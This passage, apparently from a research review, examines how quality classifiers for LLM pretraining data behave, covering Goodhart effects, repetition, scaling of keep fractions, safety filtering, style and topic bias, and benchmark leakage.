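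The 2026 version, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, also reports that training on selected web text can beat training on the reference set, even when the reference set is large enough to train on. This is hard to explain if the filter only finds more text like the reference set, because training on similar text should not beat training on the reference set itself. The result also matters for budgets, because many developers spend heavily on enlarging their trusted collections.

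### Imitating the reference set on purpose

If resemblance to the reference set isn't what helps, a method that achieves it better should not produce a better model. *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method, called CRISP. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Apple study. CRISP sorts the pool into thousands of clusters of similar passages and measures what share of the reference set falls into each. During training, it picks a cluster with probability equal to that share, then takes a random pool passage from it. This reproduces the reference set's mixture of topics, provided that the pool passages in each cluster are a fair substitute for the reference passages there.

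Nait Saada and colleagues compared CRISP with their classifier on two reference sets. CRISP gave lower loss on the reference set, as intended. When that set was ARC-Easy, CRISP also gave higher accuracy on ARC-Easy. When it was OpenOrca, the classifier gave higher accuracy, even though its selection looked less like OpenOrca. Matching the reference set more closely therefore seems to help when that set is the test itself. A general collection such as OpenOrca contains a lot of text that doesn't help with science questions, and CRISP also selects documents that resemble that text.

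The original CRISP experiments show how much can be gained by choosing training text to match the right test. Grangier and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. For each model, they chose text to match sample questions from one test, then tried the model on the other tests. In the reasoning test, a model must tell correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

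| Text chosen to match | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary web text) | 58.4% | 30.1% | 62.2% |
| ARC | 71.3% | 28.9% | 60.9% |
| MMLU | 63.4% | 33.4% | 65.2% |
| Reasoning test | 42.4% | 26.4% | 70.1% |

Selecting for ARC added 13 points on ARC-Easy, while selecting for the reasoning test subtracted 16. CRISP also beat a classifier that kept the top-scoring 2.5% of the pool. This agrees with the Apple result for ARC-Easy, because the reference set came from the test in both cases.

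Some of the other evidence favours imitation more generally. Xie and colleagues found that the closer a selection came to its target, measured by counts of words and word pairs, the better the resulting model performed, with a correlation of 0.82 across eight selection methods. However, the targets in that experiment were texts from the same tasks they later used to judge the models. Their other experiment, a more direct challenge, used Wikipedia and books as the target and tested on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks with no special connection to either. Importance sampling averaged 82.3, while taking the documents with the highest ratios averaged 81.4.

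The comparison is fair because both selections used the same ratios, but the difference is small, and taking the top documents did slightly better on four of the eight tasks. The pool may also have mattered, because Xie and colleagues selected from the Pile, whose web pages a classifier had already filtered. If filters help mainly by removing noise, a second filter of the same kind would have less noise to remove, and variety could matter more.

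In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) also worked with a cleaned pool, the English web collection C4, and got a more negative result. They used a GPT-3-style classifier and Xie and colleagues' method to select text resembling each of four tasks, then trained 125-million-parameter models on it. On two of the tasks, reading comprehension and questions about algorithms, neither method reliably beat random selection. When they selected for general ability, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, again no method based on resemblance beat random selection.

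Engstrom and colleagues estimate how much each passage would change a model's loss on the target tasks and keep those expected to lower it most, whether or not they resemble the tasks. Models trained on the method's general selection performed as well as models trained on random text with twice the computing power. Some of the passages it chose for the algorithm and trivia tasks looked like nonsense. The passages it ranked lowest for reading comprehension included questions and answers, which look like the task. Training on the lowest-ranked passages was worse than training on random ones, and Engstrom and colleagues compare them to mislabelled examples. Some text does seem to be bad for a model, but a classifier that scores text by resemblance will not necessarily identify it.

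### How bad are the removed documents?

The Apple experiments are strong evidence against imitation but weaker evidence that the removed documents are bad. Any filter that keeps some documents removes the others, so a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the kept text was especially good or the removed text especially poor. "Removing bad documents" also becomes a less natural description as the filter gets stricter. A filter that keeps half of a web crawl may well discard mostly junk, but one that keeps 1% must also discard a great deal of sound writing, as the news articles in the example illustrate.

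"Bad" could mean harmful, or merely less useful than whatever would replace it. Mohri and colleagues tested whether junk is harmful by adding it to a small sample of Common Crawl, including real web pages with their words in random order. Small models got worse, but a 330-million-parameter model that trained for long enough predicted ordinary text better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when the largest amount was added. They suggest that a shuffled page about Paris still puts "France" and "Paris" together.

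This does not contradict the Apple results, because the two studies used their data differently. Nait Saada and colleagues trained each model on 8 billion tokens out of 32 trillion, so every poor page took a place that a better page could have filled. Mohri and colleagues' models went over a small sample many times, and the shuffled pages added new material. Removing noise can therefore be worthwhile when training time is limited, even if the noise does no lasting harm.

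### A test that the score fails

Nait Saada and colleagues wanted a definition of quality that did not depend on a reference set or a benchmark. They propose one called data-conditioning. Take two datasets, one supposedly clean and one dirty, and train a model on each with the same method and the same number of examples. The clean set is better conditioned if its model predicts the dirty text at least as well as the model that trained on dirty text:

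loss on dirty text after training on clean ≤ loss on dirty text after training on dirty.

A model can do better on dirty text after training on clean text than after training on dirty text, because real training is limited and clean examples can teach the language much faster. Similarly, a person learning to read a doctor's handwriting might do well to start with print. If training were perfect, clean text would have no such advantage, since no data would prepare a model for dirty text better than dirty text itself.

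They first tried the test on a case where they knew the right answer. They made a series of datasets with a growing share of documents whose tokens were shuffled, trained a model on each, and measured every model's loss on every dataset. For the most part, models trained on cleaner sets did better on dirtier ones, as the definition requires. The exception was the model trained only on intact text, presumably because it had no shuffled documents to learn from. The pattern changed little between models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so a developer could save compute by running the test on small models. It did become narrower with more training data.

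Then they replaced the share of shuffled documents with the classifier's score, using OpenOrca as the reference set, and the ordering no longer held. When they divided the pool into separate bands by score, models trained on middling bands did better on the bottom 30% than models trained on that text, as we would expect if the bottom contains noise. But models trained on middling bands also did better on the top 5% than models trained on the top 5%, so by this test the best-scoring documents were worse training data than middling ones. The researchers suggest that the middle may be more varied.

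A filter can fail this test and still be useful. Suppose it ranked pages perfectly by how well they teach physics. A model trained on the top-ranked pages would probably be no better at predicting recipes than one trained on recipes, so the ranking would fail, but it would still suit a developer who wanted a physics tutor. Data-conditioning detects differences in cleanliness, and a score can be useful because it tracks a topic instead. Failure does count against reading the score as a single scale from bad to good. It also suggests that the noise-removal account is most convincing near the bottom of the ranking, where the score seems to separate noise from text. Near the top, it seems to separate kinds of text from one another.

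### Whether the drift does any harm

In both Gao's account of a filter that goes wrong and the Apple account of a filter that works, strict selection favours an unrepresentative slice of text, and the score is a poor measure of quality. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also found evidence that such scores measure quality poorly, since they reversed about 7% of FineWeb-Edu's decisions just by rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gao's account and the Apple account differ on whether the departure from quality makes models worse, which depends on what we want the models to do.

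Whether the Apple experiment counts against the filter depends on the goal. The U-shaped loss is a textbook case of the strong form of Goodhart's law if the goal is to predict text like the reference set, but if the goal is to answer ARC-Easy questions, the same models improve at nearly every step. No developer wants low loss on OpenOrca for its own sake, because OpenOrca was only a stand-in for good text. In that respect, Nait Saada and colleagues are right to give more weight to accuracy.

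But ARC-Easy is also a stand-in, because its few thousand school science questions cover little of what most developers want a model to do. Gao averaged over 13 tasks and saw a decline. The choice of tests may not fully explain the difference, since the two studies also used different reference sets, classifiers and models, but the Apple paper's own results also suggest that the choice matters. No reference set was best on every benchmark, and with OpenWebMath even ARC-Easy accuracy dipped once the filter became too strict, probably because the selected pages were too specialised. The CRISP results show how large such losses can be when documents are selected to match the wrong target.

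I therefore think the rising ARC-Easy curves are good evidence that strict filters can help with particular skills, but weak evidence that they are harmless overall.

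## The case that model size and computing budget set the right strength

Gao, and Nait Saada and colleagues, varied how strictly a filter selected documents, but their main experiments kept model size and training length fixed. Using their results to choose a cutoff for a larger model assumes that the best cutoff doesn't depend on model size. Several other papers reject that assumption. They argue that the right fraction of documents to keep depends on the model size and computing budget, because discarding text does more harm as these grow. A large model that has learned what it can from the best pages may still learn something from worse ones.

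These papers measure budgets in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs.

### When the good examples run out

The argument began with models that match images to captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) started with 128 million image-caption pairs and compared training on the whole pool with training on the 10% whose captions best fitted their images. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on the filtered pairs was 7.5 points more accurate, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, the model trained on the whole pool was more accurate. By then, the model trained on filtered pairs had seen each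 pair about 35 times, while the other had seen each pair fewer than four times.

Goyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to the diminishing benefit of repeating data. After about four passes, another pass over the best tenth of the pool improved a model less than a first pass over the fourth-best tenth. This explanation doesn't require a flawed score, because even a perfect ranking would leave a limited number of good pairs.

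Language models can tolerate a lot of repetition if developers adjust the training. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained 12.6-billion-parameter models for 252 billion tokens each on DCLM-Baseline, the text that DCLM's classifier selected. One group of models was trained on every token once, and the others on smaller samples repeated up to ten times. They also varied weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so makes it less likely to memorise examples. They scored the models on CORE.

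| Passes over the text | Different tokens | Normal weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Ten passes lowered performance by 6.1 points at the normal setting but only 2.7 at the best one. Even with that loss, the filtered text produced a better model than a single pass over RefinedWeb, the ten-times-larger collection from which the classifier had selected it. So a shortage of good text does not immediately justify a looser filter. But Fang and colleagues warn that if a developer has far more computing power than data, many passes over the strict selection will probably do worse than a couple of passes over the looser collection.

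How soon that happens depends on the size of the model. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that model size affects the cost of repetition only through the quantity

*z* = (*R* − 1) × *N* / *U*,

where *R* is the number of passes, *N* the number of parameters and *U* the number of different tokens. For the ten-pass models in the table, *z* is 9 × 12.6 / 25.2, or 4.5. A model ten times larger would need ten times as many different tokens to have the same *z*. A strict filter that leaves enough text for one generation of models may therefore leave too little for the next. The constants in that paper come from small models trained without weight decay, so they may not carry over. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) estimates that strong weight decay removes about 70% of the penalty for repetition, but also finds a budget beyond which more repetition does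 harm. Nor is there one safe number of passes, since *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the tolerance varies with the subject matter.

Mixing in fresh text also helps. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) could reuse a scarce collection 15 to 20 times when ordinary web text made up the rest of the training. They also tested cutoffs directly by mixing the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of a DCLM sample into unselected text from the same sample. The top 5% gave the lowest loss at small budgets, but the top 10% overtook it at about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion, the top 10% had reached a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1%, which contained only 26 million tokens.

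Sedova and colleagues attribute the gap to repetition, which fits the way the lead switched during training. But they measured loss on the classifier's own training examples. Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict selection can raise the loss on a reference set even when a model never sees a page twice. Part of the gap may therefore come from kinds of text that the top 1% lacked.

### Larger models want looser filters even without repetition

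Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, removed repetition from the comparison. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), scores documents by their similarity to the tests that developers want a model to do well on. It converts more than 14,000 practice questions from ten benchmarks, along with 10 million web documents, into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are similar. It then ranks the documents by similarity to each question, and a document's score is its best rank for any question. A page that closely matches one chemistry question therefore scores higher than a page that vaguely resembles hundreds of questions. Because the 10 million documents are less than 0.1% of the pool, BETR trains a fastText classifier to recognise the top-scoring tenth of them and uses it to score the rest of the pool.

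The researchers kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the tokens in Nemotron-CC, a web collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, and trained models on each selection at a range of budgets. Keeping 3% was best below about 10^21 FLOPs and keeping 10% was best around 10^22. Their fitted curves put 30% ahead beyond 10^23. The best percentage to keep, *F*, roughly followed

*F* = 4 × 10^−5 × *C*^0.25,

where *C* is the budget in FLOPs. Each tenfold increase in the budget thus multiplies the best keep fraction by about 1.8.

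The formula was fitted to models that used less than 10^22 FLOPs, so even the figure of 30% is an extrapolation. The formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, which some developers have already exceeded, but it isn't reliable that far beyond the data. Mizrahi and colleagues say that another kind of curve might fit better as the fraction nears 100%. The formula also assumes that a developer enlarges the model and its training text together. When Mizrahi and colleagues trained a model of fixed size for longer, the best fraction rose much more slowly, which suggests that model size matters more than training length.

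They think larger models can learn from noisier but more varied text. A narrow selection may also contain many pages that teach much the same thing, so a large model could run out of new things to learn from it before any page repeats. If the selected text actually ran out, the best cutoff would be lower still. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens, while developers commonly train large models on 15 trillion or more.

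The formula probably favours strict filters, because it is based on accuracy on the same ten benchmarks that BETR targeted. At a keep fraction of 10%, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on BETR's selection beat one trained on DCLM's selection by 66.5 to 64.8 on those benchmarks, but lost by 44.2 to 46.3 on 39 others. Mizrahi and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, because the ten benchmarks stopped being a good proxy for general ability once BETR targeted them.

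The gains were uneven even among the targeted benchmarks. A model trained without a filter needed 10.4 times as much computing power to match BETR on ARC-Easy, but only 1.8 times as much on Winogrande, a test of everyday reasoning. ARC-Easy gained the most of the ten benchmarks, so the rising ARC-Easy curves that Nait Saada and colleagues reported come from a test on which selection looks especially good.

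These results are a problem for developers who choose a cutoff by training small models, as Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb-Edu, because small models do best with stricter filters than the large model that will eventually be trained on the text. More flexible methods can have the same problem. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project that trains language models, sorts its text into 200 groups by topic and quality and decides how often to sample each one. Marin's developers repeat the best documents many times and keep some weaker ones, which Held calls "still useful". But they set the sampling rates using about 1,000 small training runs, so they may still sample high-scoring text too often for a large model.

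### Crawled text with no filter at all

Mohri and colleagues take the argument to its limit and ask whether developers should eventually stop filtering. They define the value of a dataset *D* as the lowest loss that anyone can reach with it at any cost:

L*(*D*) = the minimum, over model size *M* and training length *N*, of the loss after training on *D*.

They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it.

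| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limit on repeated lines and phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (all of the above and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

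They trained models on each version for as many passes as helped, tuning weight decay to limit the damage from repetition. They then measured average loss on three other collections, including FineWeb-Edu. With a 15-million-parameter model, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of overtaking the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens. With models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample overtook all five filters, and it did so sooner as model size increased. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37. Results on question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

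This does not conflict with Fang and colleagues' result. They fixed the budget and gave the larger collection a single pass, while Mohri and colleagues trained on each dataset with as much computing power as was useful. In Mohri and colleagues' experiment, too, unfiltered text was the worst choice at low budgets.

The strictest filter may have done worse simply because it left too little text, since 14 million tokens is very little for a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than RefinedWeb had left. Large enough models still did better on the unfiltered sample, but that sample was almost seven times bigger, so the test reduced the shortage without removing it.

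Mohri and colleagues also tested how well models cope with text that is certainly bad. Besides the pages with shuffled words, they added pages of invented words, which were random strings of three to eight letters. The invented words contained nothing useful to learn and mostly just slowed learning, but they did less harm to larger models. The researchers suggest that a large model can process junk separately from good text, and they prove that a simplified linear model does this once it has enough capacity.

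A model can only do this if it can tell which kind of text it is reading. The model trained with shuffled pages had no advantage in loss on the first token of a page, because nothing had yet shown whether the page was shuffled. A false but well-written page is just as hard to identify from beginning to end. Large models may therefore cope well with obvious junk but still be misled by the imitations that cause trouble at the top of a ranking.

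Mohri and colleagues had to extrapolate from samples to Common Crawl as a whole. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion tokens, and ten over 10 billion. The training needed therefore grew about 150-fold while the sample grew 15-fold. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text caught up on the smallest sample but never on the largest.

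They extended this trend to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens under two different assumptions, and both put the crossing point near 10^30 FLOPs. Assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, that budget would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on some 40 passes over the crawl. Assuming four passes, it would train one with about 170 trillion parameters. Mohri and colleagues put the largest training runs at around 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, about 2,000 times less than the crossing point, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

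The two estimates agree closely, but both rest on the same measurements, and the target pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested. The projection also concerns RefinedWeb, which consists mostly of hand-written rules, so it is weak evidence about learned quality scores. Only one of the five filters used such a score. The researchers also note that they tested one standard type of model, without weighting the data or training the model further. They add that small samples contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl, and that text from before 2023 contains little written by AI. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is scarce, which is currently true for every developer.

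### Removing text because it is dangerous

Some developers filter training data to stop a model from learning something. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to train models that knew little about it but remained good at biology and other subjects. They used a classifier to mark individual medical tokens, which they hid from the model during training. They measured success by how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to be equally bad at medical text. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about 7,000 times less. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was only about 30. Both factors grew with model size.

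Larger models learn more from whatever text they receive, so they miss out on more when a filter removes text. This explains both why large models stop benefiting from filters and why this filter becomes more effective with scale, since its purpose is to keep the model from learning what the removed text contains.

A quality filter can let some dull pages through and still work, but a safety filter that misses a few dangerous passages may fail. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their classifier's labels, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. They compensated by lowering the threshold until the classifier caught nearly all the medical tokens, along with many harmless ones. In models of up to 521 million parameters, this broader removal gave a better combination of poor medical knowledge and good general knowledge, provided the model was large enough.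 Larger models could relearn the other subjects from the text that remained.

Broad removal still made models of any given size worse at those other subjects, so a developer has to train a larger model to make up for the loss. The trend also may not continue. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that much more capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples the filter misses.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, and drew the filtered set from a larger pool to keep the number of documents equal. Filtering reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the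 model's above-chance accuracy. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop. Stricter thresholds mainly threatened knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. This is good evidence that a developer can remove a narrow subject without much harm to other abilities, but the study used only one model size, so it can't show how the balance changes with scale.

The same experiments also showed how a proxy can mislead. On artificial test documents, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified weapons content better than a small fine-tuned classifier, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.94. But when Chen and colleagues added the prompted model as a second check after the small one, the combined filter slightly raised accuracy on the weapons questions. No change in model size or budget would explain that failure, and they suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real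 web pages.

### Shortage, lost diversity and scoring error

A strict filter can harm a model in three ways that look alike in a graph of accuracy against strictness. It may leave so little text that the model has to repeat it, which would happen even if the score measured quality perfectly. It may leave plenty of good pages that are too similar to one another. Or the pages with the highest scores may be worse than the ones they displaced. Only the third is Goodhart's law in the sense that the score stops tracking the quality of a page, though when diversity is lost, the score also stops tracking the value of the whole collection.

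Few experiments change only one of these at a time.

| Experiment | Shortage | Diversity | Scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, one to ten passes | varies | fixed | fixed |
| Gao, 40 GB at each strictness | fixed | varies | varies |
| Mizrahi and colleagues, keeping 3% to 100% | fixed | varies | varies |
| Goyal and colleagues, keeping 10% or 100% | varies | varies | varies |
| Mohri and colleagues, five filters | varies | varies | varies |

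The comparison by Fang and colleagues isolates the effect of shortage, because all their models trained on samples of the same filtered text. Shortage does damage, but better training can undo more than half of it at ten passes. Shortage can't explain the BETR results, because no model there had to repeat its text. Scoring error alone doesn't explain them well either. If the top 3% contained worse pages than the top 30%, small models should have suffered too, but they did best on the top 3%. A loss of diversity that matters more to larger models fits better, although none of these experiments varied diversity while holding the quality of individual pages fixed.

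Gao's result is harder to explain by the budget. If the 1.3-billion-parameter model read its 40 GB about once, it used about 8 × 10^19 FLOPs, for which the BETR formula recommends keeping about 4% of the pool. With ten times that budget, the formula gives 7%, the share Gao's strictest setting kept, but accuracy had begun to fall before filtering became that strict. The two pools differ, but Nemotron-CC had already been partly cleaned, so keeping 4% of it is stricter than keeping 4% of a raw crawl. The difference in scores is probably more important, because BETR selects text that resembles the test questions, while Gao's classifier favored text that resembled pages Reddit users had linked to.

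Scoring error also doesn't disappear at very large budgets. In a second theoretical model, Mohri and colleagues consider a large, fully trained model that answers a question according to the share of relevant training examples that support each answer. Let *p* be the share that support the right answer. If a filter keeps a fraction *c* of the correct examples and a fraction *w* of the wrong ones, it lowers the loss by

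−log(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *w*/*c*).

The filter helps if *w* is smaller than *c* and hurts if *w* is larger. The formula includes neither model size nor budget, so in this limit whether the filter helps depends only on its mistakes.

To estimate *p*, the researchers had a language model check web pages that shared keywords with exam questions. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. If every page counted equally, *p* would be about 0.92. A perfect filter would then lower the loss by only 0.08, because most of the relevant pages are already correct. A filter that kept wrong pages twice as readily as right ones would raise the loss by nearly as much, 0.07.

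A better way of judging pages may also make strict filtering unnecessary at ordinary budgets. Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, replaced the usual rules and classifiers with a language model that follows a written description of useful training text. It either turns a raw web page into clean text or discards it. From the same pool, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM, and models with 157 million to 2.9 billion parameters predicted test text better after training on them. Better judgement may not explain the whole gain, because the method also extracts text differently and a larger collection needs less repetition. But if budget sets the right strength, models this small should still favour strict selection. Their improvement on a much larger collection suggests that DCLM's pipeline discarded a lot of text that was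 useful or only needed cleaning.

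## What the classifiers reward: substance, style or topic

A review of a rose and chocolate tea scored 0.52 on FineWeb-Edu's scale of educational value. After a language model rewrote it in the style of Wikipedia, it scored 2.76, enough to pass the filter. The new version had a heading and called the reviewer "a user", but readers could learn no more from it.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether educational classifiers respond to a page's content or to its style. They had Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages. They instructed it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within about 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two that Nvidia released with its Nemotron-CC collection.

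| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly passed at a cutoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, Mixtral version | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
| Nvidia, Nemotron version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu instead of 6%. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of its text. The agreement between the three classifiers is less impressive than it looks because they all use the same model to turn text into numbers. That model processes at most 512 tokens, so a rewrite could raise a page's score just by moving the informative part to the top.

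The researchers also drew 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas and scored them with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Rewriting raised the scores in every area. In books and literature, nearly three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the original median. Pages that already suited the rubric had less to gain. One of them, a classroom activity on binary code, fell from 4.17 to 4.15.

Some of the increase may be deserved, because FineWeb-Edu's rubric gives credit for coherence and a clear, consistent style. A tidier version of a muddled lesson should therefore score higher, but the tea review should not gain the rubric's third point, which requires key concepts from school curricula. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz don't report how many of the newly accepted pages resembled the tea review and how many were real lessons that had become clearer.

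They also did not check by hand whether the rewriter had kept to the facts, and they acknowledge that it must have made some mistakes. *Recycling the Web* (2025) is somewhat reassuring. It compared original pages with two kinds of rewrite and found that Wikipedia-style versions stayed closer in meaning to the originals than versions from a method that gave the model more freedom.

The researchers may have widened the 0.77-point gap between Llama's ratings and the human ones by picking pages whose scores had changed a lot and by taking equal numbers of pages from each level of Llama's scale. High ratings are rare on the web, so taking equal numbers gave the sample far more of them than a random one would have. High ratings are also the most likely to be overestimates, so some of the gap would appear even if Llama's errors averaged zero across all pages.

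Inflated ratings also harm some filters more than others. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Gemma 3 27B was among the worst models at matching human raters' scores, but it ranked documents in roughly the right order. That would be good enough for a filter that keeps the top 10%, but not for one with a fixed cutoff of 3.

### How much of the gain comes from topic

A filter can also improve a model by changing the mix of topics in its training data. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu contains a larger share of pages on education and history than FineWeb and a smaller share on business and entertainment.

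Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects. They sorted a web collection into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and comment sections. For each of two filters, they measured the mix it selected and drew random pages in the same proportions. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each selection. If a filter's benefit came only from its mix, the model trained on the matching random pages should perform just as well.

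| Training text | MMLU | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 30.3 | 51.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 54.2 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's mixture | 33.2 | 53.8 |
| DCLM filter | 33.4 | 55.1 |
| Random pages in DCLM's mixture | 32.0 | 52.8 |

The mixture alone produced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain but only 35% of DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore helped here mostly by selecting certain kinds of page more often, which a developer could have done by setting the proportions directly.

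The scores of individual pages still carried some information. Wettig and colleagues also found a mixture of categories that suited both MMLU and HellaSwag. Random pages in that mixture gave an average of 54.6. Choosing the highest-scoring pages within each category raised the average to 56.2 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 56.1 with DCLM's, so the two classifiers were about equally good at picking pages once the mixture was the same.

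The best mixture depended on the test. For MMLU it had much more science and technology, while for HellaSwag it favored tutorials and pages about homes and hobbies. Training on FineWeb-Edu's selection gave a HellaSwag score of 56.0, compared with 57.5 for random pages. Recipes count as tutorials in this scheme, so a low score for the five-spice noodle recipe might suit a developer who cares about MMLU but not one who cares about HellaSwag.

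### Pages that look like exam questions

Classifiers may also favour text that resembles the tests used to judge language models. In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) mixed 35 test questions into 99,965 FineWeb pages and ranked all the documents with four classifiers. Fifteen questions came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics) and ten from GPQA (difficult science). Each question was a separate document with its solution attached.

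DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would make these questions 20 times as common in the training data, and keeping 10%, as DCLM did, would make them ten times as common. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked test questions highly, though less consistently. The team's own classifier, which learned from ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, did not noticeably favour them.

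The reference sets probably explain the difference. A short question followed by a worked answer closely resembles DCLM's instruction pairs and Reddit explanations. FineWeb-Edu's rubric mentions exercises and solutions.

Such a filter could raise test scores in two ways without making a model better at much else. One is leakage, in which the model sees the test questions during training. Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU questions word for word in OLMo 2's training data, which included DCLM's collection, and 1% in OLMo 1's. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matching questions than on the rest. Those questions may simply be easier, though, because Mistral 7B, from a different developer, also scored 5.4 points higher on them, and one of Godey and colleagues' own models scored 6.2 points higher.

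Other evidence also suggests that leakage explains little of the gain. *DataComp-LM* found that its model's scores on most tests barely changed without the questions that overlapped heavily with its training data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found that overlap with MMLU and two other tests was highest in FineWeb-Edu, but that the matching text came from background passages and did not give away the answers.

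Practice is harder to rule out than leaked test questions. A model trained on many solved problems learns the format of exams, even if none of those problems appear in a test. Its scores may then rise more than its ability to write a letter or follow a conversation.

Godey and colleagues filtered the web text for their Gaperon models for good writing. An AI judge tended to prefer these models' text to that of comparable models in both languages, but the Gaperon models lagged on standard tests, especially HellaSwag and MMLU. The filter may not be the cause. In an earlier trial with 1.5-billion-parameter models, training on the top tenth of pages by the team's classifier gave about the same results on five tests as training on FineWeb-Edu. Godey and colleagues also list other possible causes, including their training code and the mix of data they used later in training.

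### Whose writing scores well

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) asked which writers benefit from a filter like GPT-3's. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers.

Topic had a large effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points, and doubling its length raised the score by 9.

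Articles also scored higher if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest: doubling local home values, for example, was associated with a score one percentage point higher. Together, all the school and area characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample was not random, because it covered only schools that used one website template.

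The researchers then compared the filter with three kinds of human judgement:

- **News reliability.** The filter scored about 9,900 articles from reliable outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. It found no significant difference. With samples this large, the share of articles above any given score can have differed by only about two percentage points.
- **Exam essays.** Scores for 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays about whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience.
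- **Literary prizes.** Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, the filter favoured non-fiction and longer fiction over poetry and plays.

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that any choice of reference set reflects a language ideology, a term linguists use for shared and often unspoken beliefs about which language is better. On this view no filter is neutral, and developers should say whose writing their filter favours and why. The researchers apply the same criticism to their own comparisons, noting that most Pulitzer winners have been white men.

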